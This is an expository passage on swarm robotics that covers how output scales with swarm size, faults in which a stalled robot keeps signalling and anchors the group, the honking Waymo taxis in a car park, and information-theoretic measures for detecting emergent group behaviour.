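where b is positive and c is negative. The first factor stands for what robots gain by working together and the second for what they lose to interference. Output peaks at N = −b/c, so a swarm with b = 1 and c = −0.1 does best with ten robots. Hamann fitted the curve to foraging, collective decisions and two other tasks. It is a useful summary of measurements, but an engineer who changes a robot's rule has to measure again, because nothing in the curve links b and c to the rule.

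### Thousands of foragers

Few researchers have tested foraging rules in very large groups. Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, simulated up to 16,384 robots and proposed measures of how well a rule scales. One measure starts from the ratio of a larger swarm's output to the output it would have if output grew in proportion to swarm size. If 1,000 robots gather 5,000 objects and 2,000 gather 8,000, the ratio is 0.8.

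Another measure estimates the output lost to avoidance and gives a warning if doubling the swarm more than doubles that loss. For two of the three rules tested, output peaked at about the swarm size where the warning first appeared, so a designer could stop adding robots there. The printed formula can only give positive values, but the text describes the warning as a negative value, so the plotted index must differ from the printed one.

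Under the simplest rule, a robot wandered at random until it found an object. Under the second, it remembered the objects it had seen, let those memories fade, and headed for the best one. The third added the option of dropping objects at a halfway store for others to carry home. Harwell and Gini ran each setting 50 times. The second and third rules gathered more in small swarms, but random wandering gathered the most in the largest, where 16,384 robots shared an arena of 96 by 48 metres, or about 3.6 robots per square metre. Harwell and Gini suspect that robots heading for good objects get in one another's way more than robots that wander.

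The second rule achieved almost as much with 2,048 robots as random wandering did with 8,192. Harwell and Gini still recommended about 8,192 wanderers for their example task, because that swarm coped better when conditions changed partway through a run. Their example assumed that 10,000 robots were already available, so someone who had to buy the robots might prefer the smaller swarm.

### Waiting for help that never comes

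Robots can run short of free partners as well as space. Lerman and colleagues review an experiment in which two to six small robots had to pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick was too long for one robot to pull out alone, so a robot that found one lifted it halfway and waited for a second robot to finish. If robots wait forever and there are fewer of them than sticks, the work eventually stops, because each robot is holding its own stick and none is free to help. The same rule works well when there are more robots than sticks, because some robot is always free.

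When robots are scarce, a robot holding a stick has to give up waiting after a while. According to Lerman and colleagues' equations for a slightly simplified controller, output is highest when half the robots are holding sticks and half are searching. For two robots and four sticks, this gives an average wait of just under 20 seconds, though averages are a rough guide for so few robots.

### A dead robot and a half-dead one

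So far every robot has been in working order. Faults have been studied most in a swarm that moves towards a beacon, although each robot can sense only whether the beacon is visible, not where it is. Robots at the front can see the beacon and block the view of those behind. A robot that sees the beacon keeps slightly further from its neighbours than one that doesn't. When a front robot meets one behind it, the front robot turns away first and the other keeps coming, so the whole group drifts towards the beacon. A separate rule keeps the group together.

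This swarm can stall even without a fault. In Hamann's simulations of a similar rule, runs with fewer than about 15 robots all behaved alike. In larger groups, some swarms advanced normally, while others stayed in place as their robots made constant U-turns to keep together. The simulation had no randomness once it started, so the robots' starting positions determined which happened. Because of this split, the average speed over all runs could be one that almost no single run showed.

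Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, listed six faults a robot in such a swarm could have and worked out the effect of each on five group behaviours, such as staying together, reaching the beacon and surrounding it. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one. The other six were serious, and in all of them a robot stopped moving while its radio kept working. The cause was either a motor failure or, in the worst case, a fault in the robot's control software.

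A robot that lost all power had no effect on any of the five behaviours. It sends no messages, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive round it. A robot whose motors fail still broadcasts its presence, so its neighbours count it as a member of the swarm. They turn back when they start to lose contact, so the failed robot acts as an anchor.

After this theoretical analysis, Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots that used infrared light to stay together. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, in ten runs of each case.

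| Failed robots | Average time to get clear | Runs in which the swarm reached the beacon |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds | all |
| One dead | 387 seconds | all |
| Two dead | 453 seconds | all |
| One with failed motors, still signalling | 879 seconds | all |
| Two with failed motors, still signalling | 1,279 seconds | 6 of 10 |

Times varied a lot between runs. With one motor failure, the standard deviation was 417 seconds, so the figure of 879 seconds is rough, but the gap between a dead robot and a signalling one is still large. Even when the swarm escaped from two signalling robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

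### Do more robots make a swarm more robust?

Swarms are commonly said to tolerate faults because they have many robots. If each robot fails with probability p, the chance that all N fail is p^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. With p = 0.1, a group of three has a 99.9% chance that at least one robot survives. Harwell and Gini make a similar claim, that failures may slow a swarm but don't prevent it from reaching its objective.

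The argument works when any single robot could finish the job alone, as in collecting pucks. Bjerknes and Winfield call this parallel work, and contrast it with team work, which needs several robots to interact. Their swarm needed at least five robots to move towards the beacon, so a single surviving robot could not have done it.

Signalling robots that can't move add a second problem, because every extra robot is another possible anchor. Winfield and Nembrini gave the swarm's reliability, meaning the probability that it operates without failure, as

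R = (1 − a)^N − d^N

where a is the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and d the probability that it dies completely. With a = 0.001 and d = 0.1, reliability is highest at three or four robots, at about 99.6%. It falls to about 90% for 100 robots and 37% for 1,000. The formula is too harsh in one respect, since it assumes that a single anchor ruins the swarm, and the later experiments showed that ten robots always escaped from one. It is too generous in another, because it counts the swarm as working while even one robot survives.

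Bjerknes and Winfield built a more careful model from their measurements. They found that the speed of a swarm of N robots falls as 1/√N, while its diameter grows as √N. To leave a failed robot behind, the swarm has to move half its diameter on average, so the time this takes grows in proportion to N. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot, so a swarm of 40 would need almost an hour.

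Other robots can fail during that hour. The model assumes that each robot runs for eight hours on average between failures, a figure from two years of records on 13 robots, and that the swarm can cope if at most 10% of its robots fail before it gets clear. The expected number of failures in that time grows roughly with the square of N, because a larger swarm has more robots and takes longer to get clear, while the number it can tolerate grows only in proportion to N. The model's formula gives the following results.

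| Robots | Time to get clear of one failed robot | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | under 1% |

The values for 20 and 40 robots match the roughly 0.9 and 0.5 that Bjerknes and Winfield report. If each robot runs for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm of 70 reaches a reliability of 0.9.

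These numbers are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary swarm. The model treats every breakdown as the worst kind, but the eight-hour figure covers all breakdowns, many of which would stop a robot without hindering the others. The 10% limit comes from swarms of ten, and nobody tested it at 40 or 80. The general point is better supported. If recovery time grows with swarm size, then beyond some size, failures arrive faster than the swarm can recover from them. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust and scalable by default, and they seem to have found one.

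The usual proposal is to give robots a kind of immune response, so that healthy robots recognise a faulty one and stop reacting to it. But to judge whether a neighbour has stalled, a robot must estimate its own motion, and Shefi et al. note that this estimate is prone to error. Another option is to resolve faults before they hinder the swarm, since many develop gradually. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that this did as well as or better than waiting for a failure in almost all the cases tested.

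### Robotaxis in a car park

A rule that works well for separate machines can go wrong when many of them gather, as happened in San Francisco. On 28 July 2024, people living next to a car park where Waymo keeps its driverless taxis between rides began to hear the cars honking at one another, often around four in the morning. One resident told the Los Angeles Times that it happened several times a day and at all hours of the night (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

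The cause was a recently added software feature that made a car honk when another car reversed too close to it, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. Waymo had added it to prevent low-speed collisions. The company said that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it hadn't expected the feature to go off so often in its own car parks. ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) gives the same explanation.

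A Waymo car on a street seldom has another car backing towards it, but a resident's video showed more than two dozen Waymos together in the car park. The number of pairs that could get too close rises from one with two cars to 276 with 24. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* adds that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or queued back into the street. According to Waymo, the cars honked in response to reversing cars, not to other honks. So density caused the honking, much as it causes avoidance among foraging robots.

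Waymo updated the software at least twice to stop the honking, which came back one weekend after the company had announced a fix. Its director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, then apologised on a livestream of the car park that a neighbour had set up. According to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, he said that all the taxis now had an update that stopped them honking when they were near one another. He explained that Waymo had intended the cars to honk to avoid collisions on public roads, but not in the car park.

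The taxis are not a swarm in the strict sense, because they carry passengers on separate trips for a company that runs them as a fleet and have no task as a group. But each car followed its own rule about the cars near it, and the result appeared only where many of them stood close together. A test of one car in city traffic would rarely produce that condition.

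## Measuring emergence from data

The honking taxis were easy to notice without statistics, but other group-level properties are harder to see. An engineer who suspects one may have only a recording of each robot's position over time. An order parameter calculated from that recording shows how organised the group was, but not whether the group variable contains information that the records of individual robots lack. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits.

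### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A robot's heading has an entropy of 3 bits if the robot is equally likely to face any of eight compass directions, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which way it faces. The entropy is 0 if the robot always faces north, and 0.47 bits if it faces north 90% of the time and south otherwise.

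Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose two robots each face north half the time and south half the time, and they face the same way 90% of the time. Each has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 1.47 bits, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If their headings were independent, it would be 0.

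Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it gives no hint of which robot influences the other. Transfer entropy adds a direction by looking one step ahead:

T(Y→X) = H(X′ | X) − H(X′ | X, Y)

X′ is the next state of X, and the bar means "given". Suppose robot Y picks north or south at random every second, and robot X copies that choice a second later. X's present direction doesn't help predict its next one, so the first term is 1 bit. Y's present direction determines X's next one, so the second term is 0. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from Y to X and 0 from X to Y. The mutual information between their directions at any one moment is also 0, because X's direction is Y's previous choice, which is independent of Y's present one.

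### Entropy differences

The simplest proposal, by Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer, treats emergence as a fall in entropy. The analyst picks an attribute such as heading, calculates its entropy across the swarm at the start and at the end, and subtracts the second from the first. The analyst must then remove any part of the difference that comes from describing the swarm more coarsely at the end. For example, if the analyst sorts evenly spread headings into 16 sectors at the start and 4 at the end, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 2 although no robot has turned.

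In *From Disorder to Design*, Vijayan, Karpagavalli and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 agents moving in three dimensions, each with a phase, which is its position in an internal cycle. The entropy of the phases fell to zero after about 750 units of time when the settings favoured synchronisation, but stayed at its maximum when they opposed it.

A fall in entropy is evidence that the group became more orderly, but it doesn't show how. Drones in a light show that all turn north by following preset flight plans lose as much entropy as a flock whose members reach the same heading by aligning with one another.

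A related measure of lasting order is persistent mutual information, which Ball, Diakonova and MacKay introduced in 2010. It is the information that a system's distant past provides about its distant future. Gmeiner (2018), in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, describes it as a kind of memory that the system stores permanently. A ring of robots that picks clockwise or anticlockwise at random and keeps that direction forever would score 1 bit. The 19 Kilobots described earlier would score 0, because they sometimes reversed by chance and so their present direction gives no information about their direction in the far future. The same applies to any swarm with enough noise to reverse eventually, which limits the measure's use for robots.

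### The whole against its parts

Other measures ask whether a group variable predicts its own future better than the individuals do. Anil Seth's G-emergence, from 2010, builds on Granger causality, in which one series of measurements "causes" another if it improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. As Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, describe it, a group variable V is G-emergent from the parts X if two conditions hold:

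- **Autonomy.** V's present value helps to predict its next value, even for someone who knows the present state of every part: I(V; V′ | X) > 0.
- **Dependence.** The parts help to predict V's next value, even for someone who knows V's present value: I(X; V′ | V) > 0.

The first condition is awkward for a swarm because polarization is calculated from the robots' headings, so it cannot improve a perfect prediction made from those headings. A positive result can therefore occur only if the statistical model makes imperfect use of the individual robots' records.

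Rosas and colleagues raise a different problem: V can meet both conditions even when V alone doesn't predict its own future at all. Suppose V and X are two fair coin flips, and V's next value is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Once either flip is known, the other determines V's next value, so both conditions hold, with 1 bit each. But V alone provides no information about its next value.

Their own definition avoids this. A group variable is causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides by itself. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of data, so they also derived a simpler criterion:

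Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

The first term is the information the group variable V provides about its own next value. The bracket sums the information each of the n parts provides about that value. If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. When the data come from passive observation, "causal" only means that V helps to predict.

Their main example uses several random bits. The group variable is the parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step the parity stays the same with probability 0.9, and the bits are otherwise random. With three bits, the state 101 is even, so the next state is also even (000, 011, 101 or 110) with probability 0.9.

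Even and odd are equally likely overall, so the next parity has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the present parity changes the odds to 90/10, which reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits. The present parity therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the next. Knowing only one of the state's three bits provides none. For example, if the first bit is 1, the state could be 100, 101, 110 or 111, two of which are even and two odd. So Ψ = 0.53 − 0 = 0.53.

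Rosas and colleagues call this extreme case causal decoupling, because the parity at one step predicts the parity at the next, while no single bit predicts anything or can be predicted. In a second example, the parity at one step determines the first bit at the next step, and the other bits are coin flips. They call this downward causation, because a property of the whole determines one of the parts.

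Causal emergence differs from Bedau's weak emergence. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the parity system is not weakly emergent in his sense, because there is an obvious shortcut for predicting it. They also tried the criterion on the Game of Life, Bedau's main example. They launched small moving patterns at one another on a 15-by-15 grid and used the types of pattern present as the group variable. Over 50,000 runs, Ψ was about 0.58, so the types present before a collision predicted the types present 1,000 steps later better than the individual cells did.

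### Ten simulated birds and ten fish

In a test on flocks, Rosas and colleagues simulated ten boids in a square 200 units wide with wrap-around edges. The boids followed a version of Reynolds's three rules. The group variable was the position of the flock's centre of mass. The team varied only the strength of avoidance and ran each setting 25 times for 5,000 steps.

Without avoidance, the boids circled a centre of mass that hardly moved. Under strong avoidance, they scattered. In between, flocks formed and broke up, and Ψ was positive only in this middle range, in line with what Seth had found with his own measure. Under strong avoidance, the criterion failed because the centre of mass was a poor predictor of its own future. It also failed without avoidance, where the centre of mass was a good predictor but the ten boids' separate contributions added up to more.

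Rosas and colleagues point out that a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information many times. For example, if ten robots always face the same way, north or south, and keep that direction from one step to the next with probability 0.9, their common heading provides 0.53 bits about its own future. Each robot's heading provides the same information, so the sum over ten robots is 5.31 bits. Ψ is therefore about −4.8 bits, even though the robots always move together.

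*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this repeated counting. The first correction estimates the information that all n parts share as the smallest amount that any one part provides, then adds back n − 1 times that amount. In the example, this adds 9 × 0.53 bits and brings Ψ to exactly 0, which is reasonable because any one robot provides all the information that the group variable does. Further corrections deal with information that smaller subgroups share.

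The team repeated the boid simulation at three avoidance strengths, with 20 runs each.

| Avoidance | What the boids did | Average Ψ, uncorrected | Average Ψ, first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circled in a rigid group | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | Flocked loosely | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | Moved almost at random | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |

The correction matters most for the rigid group, which the original criterion had missed. Applying all the corrections made a larger difference. Ψ was then highest for the rigid group and fell steadily as avoidance increased, so the peak in the middle disappeared. Sas and colleagues want more settings tested before drawing a firm conclusion. For now, whether emergence is greatest between order and disorder seems to depend on which version of the measure one uses.

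They also analysed recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese freshwater fish, swimming in a shallow tank. They had expected Ψ to be positive for all six. The uncorrected average was −0.01 because the fish swam so alike that their shared information hid the effect. The first correction raised the average to 0.98.

### Robots that ignore one another

A positive value also needs care, because it does not require any interaction. Suppose ten robots wander independently along parallel tracks, and each robot's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position a second later. If the positions follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between two quantities with correlation ρ is

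I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

The group's average position also has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a second later, which gives 1.20 bits. A single robot's position has a correlation of 0.9/√10, or about 0.28, with the group's average a second later, which gives 0.061 bits. The values for the ten robots add up to 0.61 bits, so Ψ is 0.59. The first correction adds 0.55, raising Ψ to 1.14.

This follows from the definition and is not a mistake in the method. No single robot determines the average of ten, so the average contains something that each robot lacks. But these robots do not interact, so their average is not emergent in the sense swarm engineers usually mean. The same effect might explain why the boids that moved almost at random still scored 0.34.

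One safeguard is to calculate Ψ again for artificial groups, made by taking the first robot's track from one run, the second robot's from another, and so on. Each track keeps its pattern of movement, but the robots in such a group cannot have influenced one another. Only the difference between the real and the artificial groups could be evidence of interaction, and it is not conclusive, because a gust of wind that pushes all the drones at once would also create a difference. Removing a robot, as with the six agents on a ring, is a stronger test.

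### How long to watch a flock

In several physical systems, the mutual information between neighbours peaks at a phase transition and falls towards zero on both sides, so researchers have used the peak to locate transitions. Barnett, Brown and Bossomaier (2017), in *Anomalous behaviour of mutual information in finite flocks*, tested this method on the Vicsek model, in which each agent follows its neighbours' average heading with some error. They simulated groups of about 1,000 agents and measured the mutual information between neighbours' headings.

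In short recordings, the mutual information peaked at the transition, as expected. As the recordings got longer, the peak flattened and the values at low noise kept rising. In the limit of very long recordings, there was no peak, and the mutual information grew without bound as the noise approached zero.

This happens because a finite flock slowly changes direction. An analyst could sort the headings of a perfectly aligned flock into eight sectors. If the flock flies north throughout the recording, one agent's heading adds nothing to what the analyst already knows about its neighbour's, and the mutual information is 0. If the recording lasts until the flock has spent equal time in all eight sectors, each sector is equally likely at a randomly chosen moment, and one agent's heading determines its neighbour's. The mutual information is then 3 bits, although the agents and their rule are the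 same. With exact angles instead of sectors, the mutual information has no upper limit, because better alignment always lets one heading predict another more precisely.

Transfer entropy has a similar problem, which *Information flow in finite flocks* (Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett, 2019) studied in the same model. The paper measured how much the headings of the whole flock reduce the uncertainty about one agent's next heading, beyond what the agent's own heading provides. Once the neighbours' average heading is known, only the agent's random error remains uncertain, so the team could calculate the measure without recording any neighbours. An analyst who does not already know the rule and the distribution of the errors cannot use this shortcut.

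In short recordings, the information flow peaked at the transition. In long ones, it stayed near 0.72 bits from the transition down to almost no noise, apart from a peak for fast agents. In a well-aligned flock, an agent's heading changes because it makes a new error and because it turns towards a local average that differs slightly from its present heading. The two contribute about equally, and knowing the average removes the uncertainty about the turn. Their proportions stay the same however small the changes become, so a flock that barely wavers has as much information flow as one that wavers a hundred times more.

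How agents choose neighbours also affects the result. In Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018), *Information flow in finite flocks with topological interactions*, each agent followed a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of every agent within a fixed distance. With this rule, both measures approached their long-term values in much shorter recordings. For slow agents, information flow stayed near 0.72 bits at noise levels up to about twice the one at which order broke down, so a high value did not mean that the flock was orderly.

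The reason was that these flocks broke up. The model has no rule to keep agents apart, so they gathered in tight clusters whose members were all one another's nearest neighbours. The clusters then flew off in different directions, so a short recording covered many headings at once and resembled a long one. In one simulation of 1,000 agents that all started with the same heading, the order parameter was 0.97 after 3,000 steps and 0.75 after 7,000. Other researchers had earlier stopped at 3,000 steps and reported consensus. A group that passes a short test could therefore still break up later, even if its rule and noise stay the same.

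Transfer entropy can still help follow a single disturbance through a group. Samsuzzaman, Hasanuzzaman and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Of Information In a Mechanically Quenched Confined Flock*, simulated a cluster of moving particles inside a soft circular wall, then suddenly made the wall hard. They calculated local transfer entropy, which has a value for each particle at each time step, and found that information crossed the whole cluster at a steady speed. An engineer might trace the effect of a faulty robot in the same way.

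### How much data the estimates need

Estimating mutual information from continuous headings requires knowing how often each combination of values occurs. Barnett and colleagues had to process about 2 billion data points for a single long run of 500 agents. Ψ needs much less data because it compares only two quantities at a time, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of robots. Rosas and colleagues still used 25 runs of 5,000 steps for ten boids, and the fish recordings were 10,000 frames long.

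Robot experiments tend to be shorter. In the drone flights near Bordeaux, the team changed the alignment gain every minute. At the 20 frames per second of the fish recordings, that would give 1,200 frames per setting, and successive frames are nearly identical. Longer recordings would help only if the group behaved the same way throughout, which is hard to arrange outdoors. Many short flights from different starting positions may be better, although the finite-flock results imply that pooling them would change the mutual information. Whichever method the analyst uses, it makes sense to report how the value changes with recording length.

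### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues published a theory in 2013 that is based on intervention instead of observation. The analyst puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the chosen state provides about the next one. This quantity is called effective information. The analyst then groups states together and repeats the calculation. If a coarser description has more effective information, the system is causally emergent.

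A ring of robots illustrates how this could happen. Noise shuffles the robots, so their exact arrangement now may be a poor guide to their exact arrangement a minute later. But if they form a ring now, they may be almost certain to form one then. In that case, the coarse description, "the robots form a ring", has more reliable causes and effects than the detailed one.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory because the first version missed some cases. The new version scores each description by

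determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor and 0 if all successors are equally likely. Specificity is 1 if the states' effects are spread evenly and lower if many states lead to the same few successors.

One of his examples has eight states in two blocks of four. Each state leads to any of the four states in its own block with equal probability, so 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the next state remain uncertain. Determinism is therefore 1/3, specificity is 1, and the score is 1/3. When each block counts as one state, the system has two states, each leading only to itself, and the score rises to 1. The old measure multiplied the same score by the logarithm of the number of states. That gave 1/3 × 3 = 1 bit for the detailed description and 1 × 1 = 1 bit for the coarse one, so it showed no emergence.

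In another eight-state example, only four of the states are interchangeable, and merging them raises the score from 0.66 to 1. Hoel also tracks which merging steps contribute to the gain. He calls a system more complex if the gain is spread over several scales than if it all comes from one.

Hoel objects to measures like that of Rosas and colleagues because mutual information depends on which states a recording contains, whereas a causal relationship should not. Results from finite flocks support this objection, since the same rule gave very different values in short and long recordings. Rosas and colleagues had already criticised the 2013 theory for treating every state as equally likely, which gives weight to transitions that the system never makes. The theory also requires the exact probabilities of all transitions, which are seldom available.

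Hoel's method is very hard to apply to a swarm in practice. Ten robots with eight possible headings each have about a billion joint states, even ignoring their positions, and there are far more ways to group those states. Hoel suggests approximations that avoid searching through all the groupings, but someone would still have to describe the transitions between states. The method seems better suited to a small model of a swarm, such as one that only counts how many robots are searching, carrying or avoiding, than to raw recordings.

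### Choosing the group variable and the parts

To use Ψ, the analyst has to propose a group variable, and with a poor choice the test can miss an emergent property that another variable would reveal. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have a causally emergent variable only if its parts have synergy, meaning that together they provide information about the future that none of them provides separately. This partly solves the problem, because one can test for synergy without naming any variable. But current methods for measuring synergy directly work only for fairly small systems, and testing for synergy doesn't identify good candidate variables.

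*Emergence*, a 2025 review, compares this approach with Hoel's first theory and counts it as an advantage that this approach doesn't require deciding in advance how to group the states. The advantage is real but limited, because choosing a group variable is also a decision about what to look at.

The group variable must also be calculated entirely from the recorded parts. If someone used the outdoor temperature, Ψ would be positive, because today's temperature predicts tomorrow's and no robot's heading predicts it. Unrecorded influences can make Ψ misleading in a similar way.

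The result also depends on how the parts are defined. Rosas and colleagues described each boid by how its distance from the centre of the arena changed, while Sas and colleagues used its distance from the flock's centre of mass for the same simulation. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the same recording without either making an error. This is a milder form of the observer-dependence that Vega and Nowzari describe. Stating the variable, the parts and the time step removes most of the ambiguity.

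### Few tests on physical robots

Nearly all the tests described here used simulations, and the fish are the closest thing to a swarm of physical robots. Studies of real robots tend to use simpler statistics. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses ten recorded runs in which 100 Kilobots had to choose between two identical sites. It tracks the decision bias, which is near 0 when the swarm is split and near 1 when almost all the robots back one site, and measures how much this bias varied between runs.

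The variance between runs peaked at about step 305 of roughly 2,500, then fell sharply as the swarm settled, which fits the idea that a swarm is easily swayed just before it decides. The method needs no information estimates and no assumption about how the robots influence one another. However, ten runs are few for estimating a variance, and the method cannot separate the group's contribution from the individuals'. An obvious next step would be to calculate Ψ from the same recordings, with artificial groups for comparison.

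### Useful and harmful properties

A reliable positive value of Ψ would not show whether the property is desirable. A flock that stays together and a flock that keeps drifting into a wall could both have a centre of mass that predicts its own future. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) concludes that the sign of Ψ can be evidence of emergence, but its magnitude does not measure the level of emergence, so a flock with Ψ = 0.8 is not necessarily more emergent than one with Ψ = 0.6.

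Ψ would not detect some harmful behaviour. If a group of foraging robots jams completely, the group variable stays constant. A constant has no entropy, so it has no mutual information with anything, and Ψ is 0. A swarm permanently deadlocked between two options would score 0 for the same reason.

Some evidence on how such measures relate to performance comes from teams of AI language models working together on a task, rather than from robots. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that these teams met the criterion of Rosas and colleagues. But *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that neither synergy nor shared information alone predicted success. Teams did better when they had both, which the study attributes to members agreeing on the goal while taking different roles. Robots that share a goal and divide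 the work might follow the same pattern, but nobody can tell from Ψ whether they do. Engineers have to measure the task itself, such as pucks delivered or the smallest distance between drones, alongside any measure of emergence.

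## Finding group behaviours nobody specified

Ψ and the other measures in the previous section can only test a group variable that someone has already named, so they don't help an engineer who does not know what a swarm might do. Some researchers explore models and simulations before deployment to find out which behaviours are possible. Others have the robots monitor for unexpected changes during deployment.

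### Subtracting the parts from the whole

In 2003 Kubik proposed a literal version of the idea that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. The analyst lists every state that the group reaches when its members interact, and every state that comes from combining what the members do alone. Emergence is whatever appears only in the first list:

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, extended the method to agents that move, differ in type, and join or leave. The L stands for "language". The method models each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and all the agents write on one shared tape. A "word" on the tape describes the contents of every cell in the environment, and so one state of the whole system.

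In a corridor of four cells, robot A starts in cell 1 and drives right, and robot B starts in cell 4 and drives left. Each moves one cell per step and stops if a wall or another robot is in the way. Alone, each robot visits all four cells, so combining the two gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of positions. Together, they move from cells 1 and 4 to cells 2 and 3, where they block each other. Both of these pairs are among the 16, so subtracting the 16 from the pairs the robots reach together leaves nothing, even though the robots are jammed.

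The result changes if the state also records whether each robot is moving. Alone, A stops only in cell 4 and B only in cell 1. Together, they stop in cells 2 and 3. No combination of the solo runs contains those stops, so the method flags the jam. It needs no prior description of a jam, but someone has to decide to record whether the robots are moving.

The list of combinations grows very quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can be in k states when alone, n robots have kⁿ combinations. Ten robots in a corridor of 20 cells would have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, including many that put two robots in the same cell. Szabo and Teo measured the growth with simulated ducks and geese that followed versions of Reynolds's three rules on an 8 by 8 grid. They ran each flock from a random start until a state repeated, and averaged ten runs.

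| Birds | States the flock reached | Combinations without interaction | States left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

These totals are about what one would expect if each bird alone passed through five or six states. Processing ten birds took about an hour.

Szabo and Teo avoid computing the combinations by estimating how far interaction has moved the flock from where it would be if every bird had flown alone. They express this on a scale from 0 to 1 and flag any state above 0.1. This let them analyse 1,024 birds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in about nine hours. However, the method flagged 4,060 of the 4,072 states, so it hardly narrowed the search. Someone still has to name a property, such as "at least five birds of one type fly together", and check the flagged states for it.

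The shortcut also ignores indirect interaction, so it would not suit robots that influence one another through the bricks they lay. Both versions cover only the states that the simulation visited, so neither list would include a jam that needs a different starting arrangement or a twentieth bird.

Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, consider other shortcuts. One scores a state by how close each agent is to its nearest neighbour, which works only where closeness indicates interaction. Another draws a graph of which agents interact and compares it with graphs from systems already known to show emergence. This could recognise a familiar problem in a new swarm, but would probably miss a behaviour unlike any in the known systems.

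### Searching for new behaviours in simulation

An engineer can run thousands of different programs and see what the swarm does, rather than analysing one. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2016), Brown, Turner and colleagues set out to find every group behaviour that a particular kind of robot can produce. Their robots had two wheels and the one-bit sensor described earlier. A complete program for such a robot is four numbers: the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects a robot, and their speeds when it does not.

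Their tool was novelty search, a form of evolutionary search that rewards a program for producing something new instead of for doing a task well. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) had already used it to design swarm controllers. It found several different solutions to the same task, and avoided the dead ends into which a task score can lead a search. To map out behaviours, the procedure runs as follows:

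1. Simulate a batch of programs, each in its own swarm.
2. Describe what each swarm did with a short list of numbers.
3. Score each program by how much its list differs from those already in an archive, and add the new lists to the archive.
4. Alter and combine the programs with the highest scores to make the next batch, and repeat.
5. Sort the archive into clusters and show a person one example from each.

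The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the archive:

Novelty(b) = (1/k) Σ dist(b, Aᵢ)

Suppose two numbers, spread and rotation, describe a swarm's behaviour, and the archive holds (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0). With k = 2, a new behaviour at (0.5, 0.9) scores about 0.92 because its two nearest neighbours are far away. One at (0.1, 0.05) scores 0.05 because it is close to two archived behaviours. A behaviour scores less if it turns up again after being archived, which pushes the search towards new behaviours.

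Brown, Turner and colleagues used five numbers: average speed, two measures of rotation about the swarm's centre, the swarm's spread, and how much the robots' distances from the centre vary. The search turned up five recognisable patterns:

- **Aggregation.** The robots gather in a cluster.
- **Dispersal.** They move apart and cover the arena.
- **Cyclic pursuit.** They form an evenly spaced, rotating ring, which Vega and Nowzari call milling.
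- **Milling.** In this literature, the word means that robots circle a common centre without forming a neat ring.
- **Wall-following.** They travel along the edge of the arena.

Only milling was new for robots this simple. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, count six behaviours in total, but the sixth is "random", a category for swarms with no recognisable pattern.

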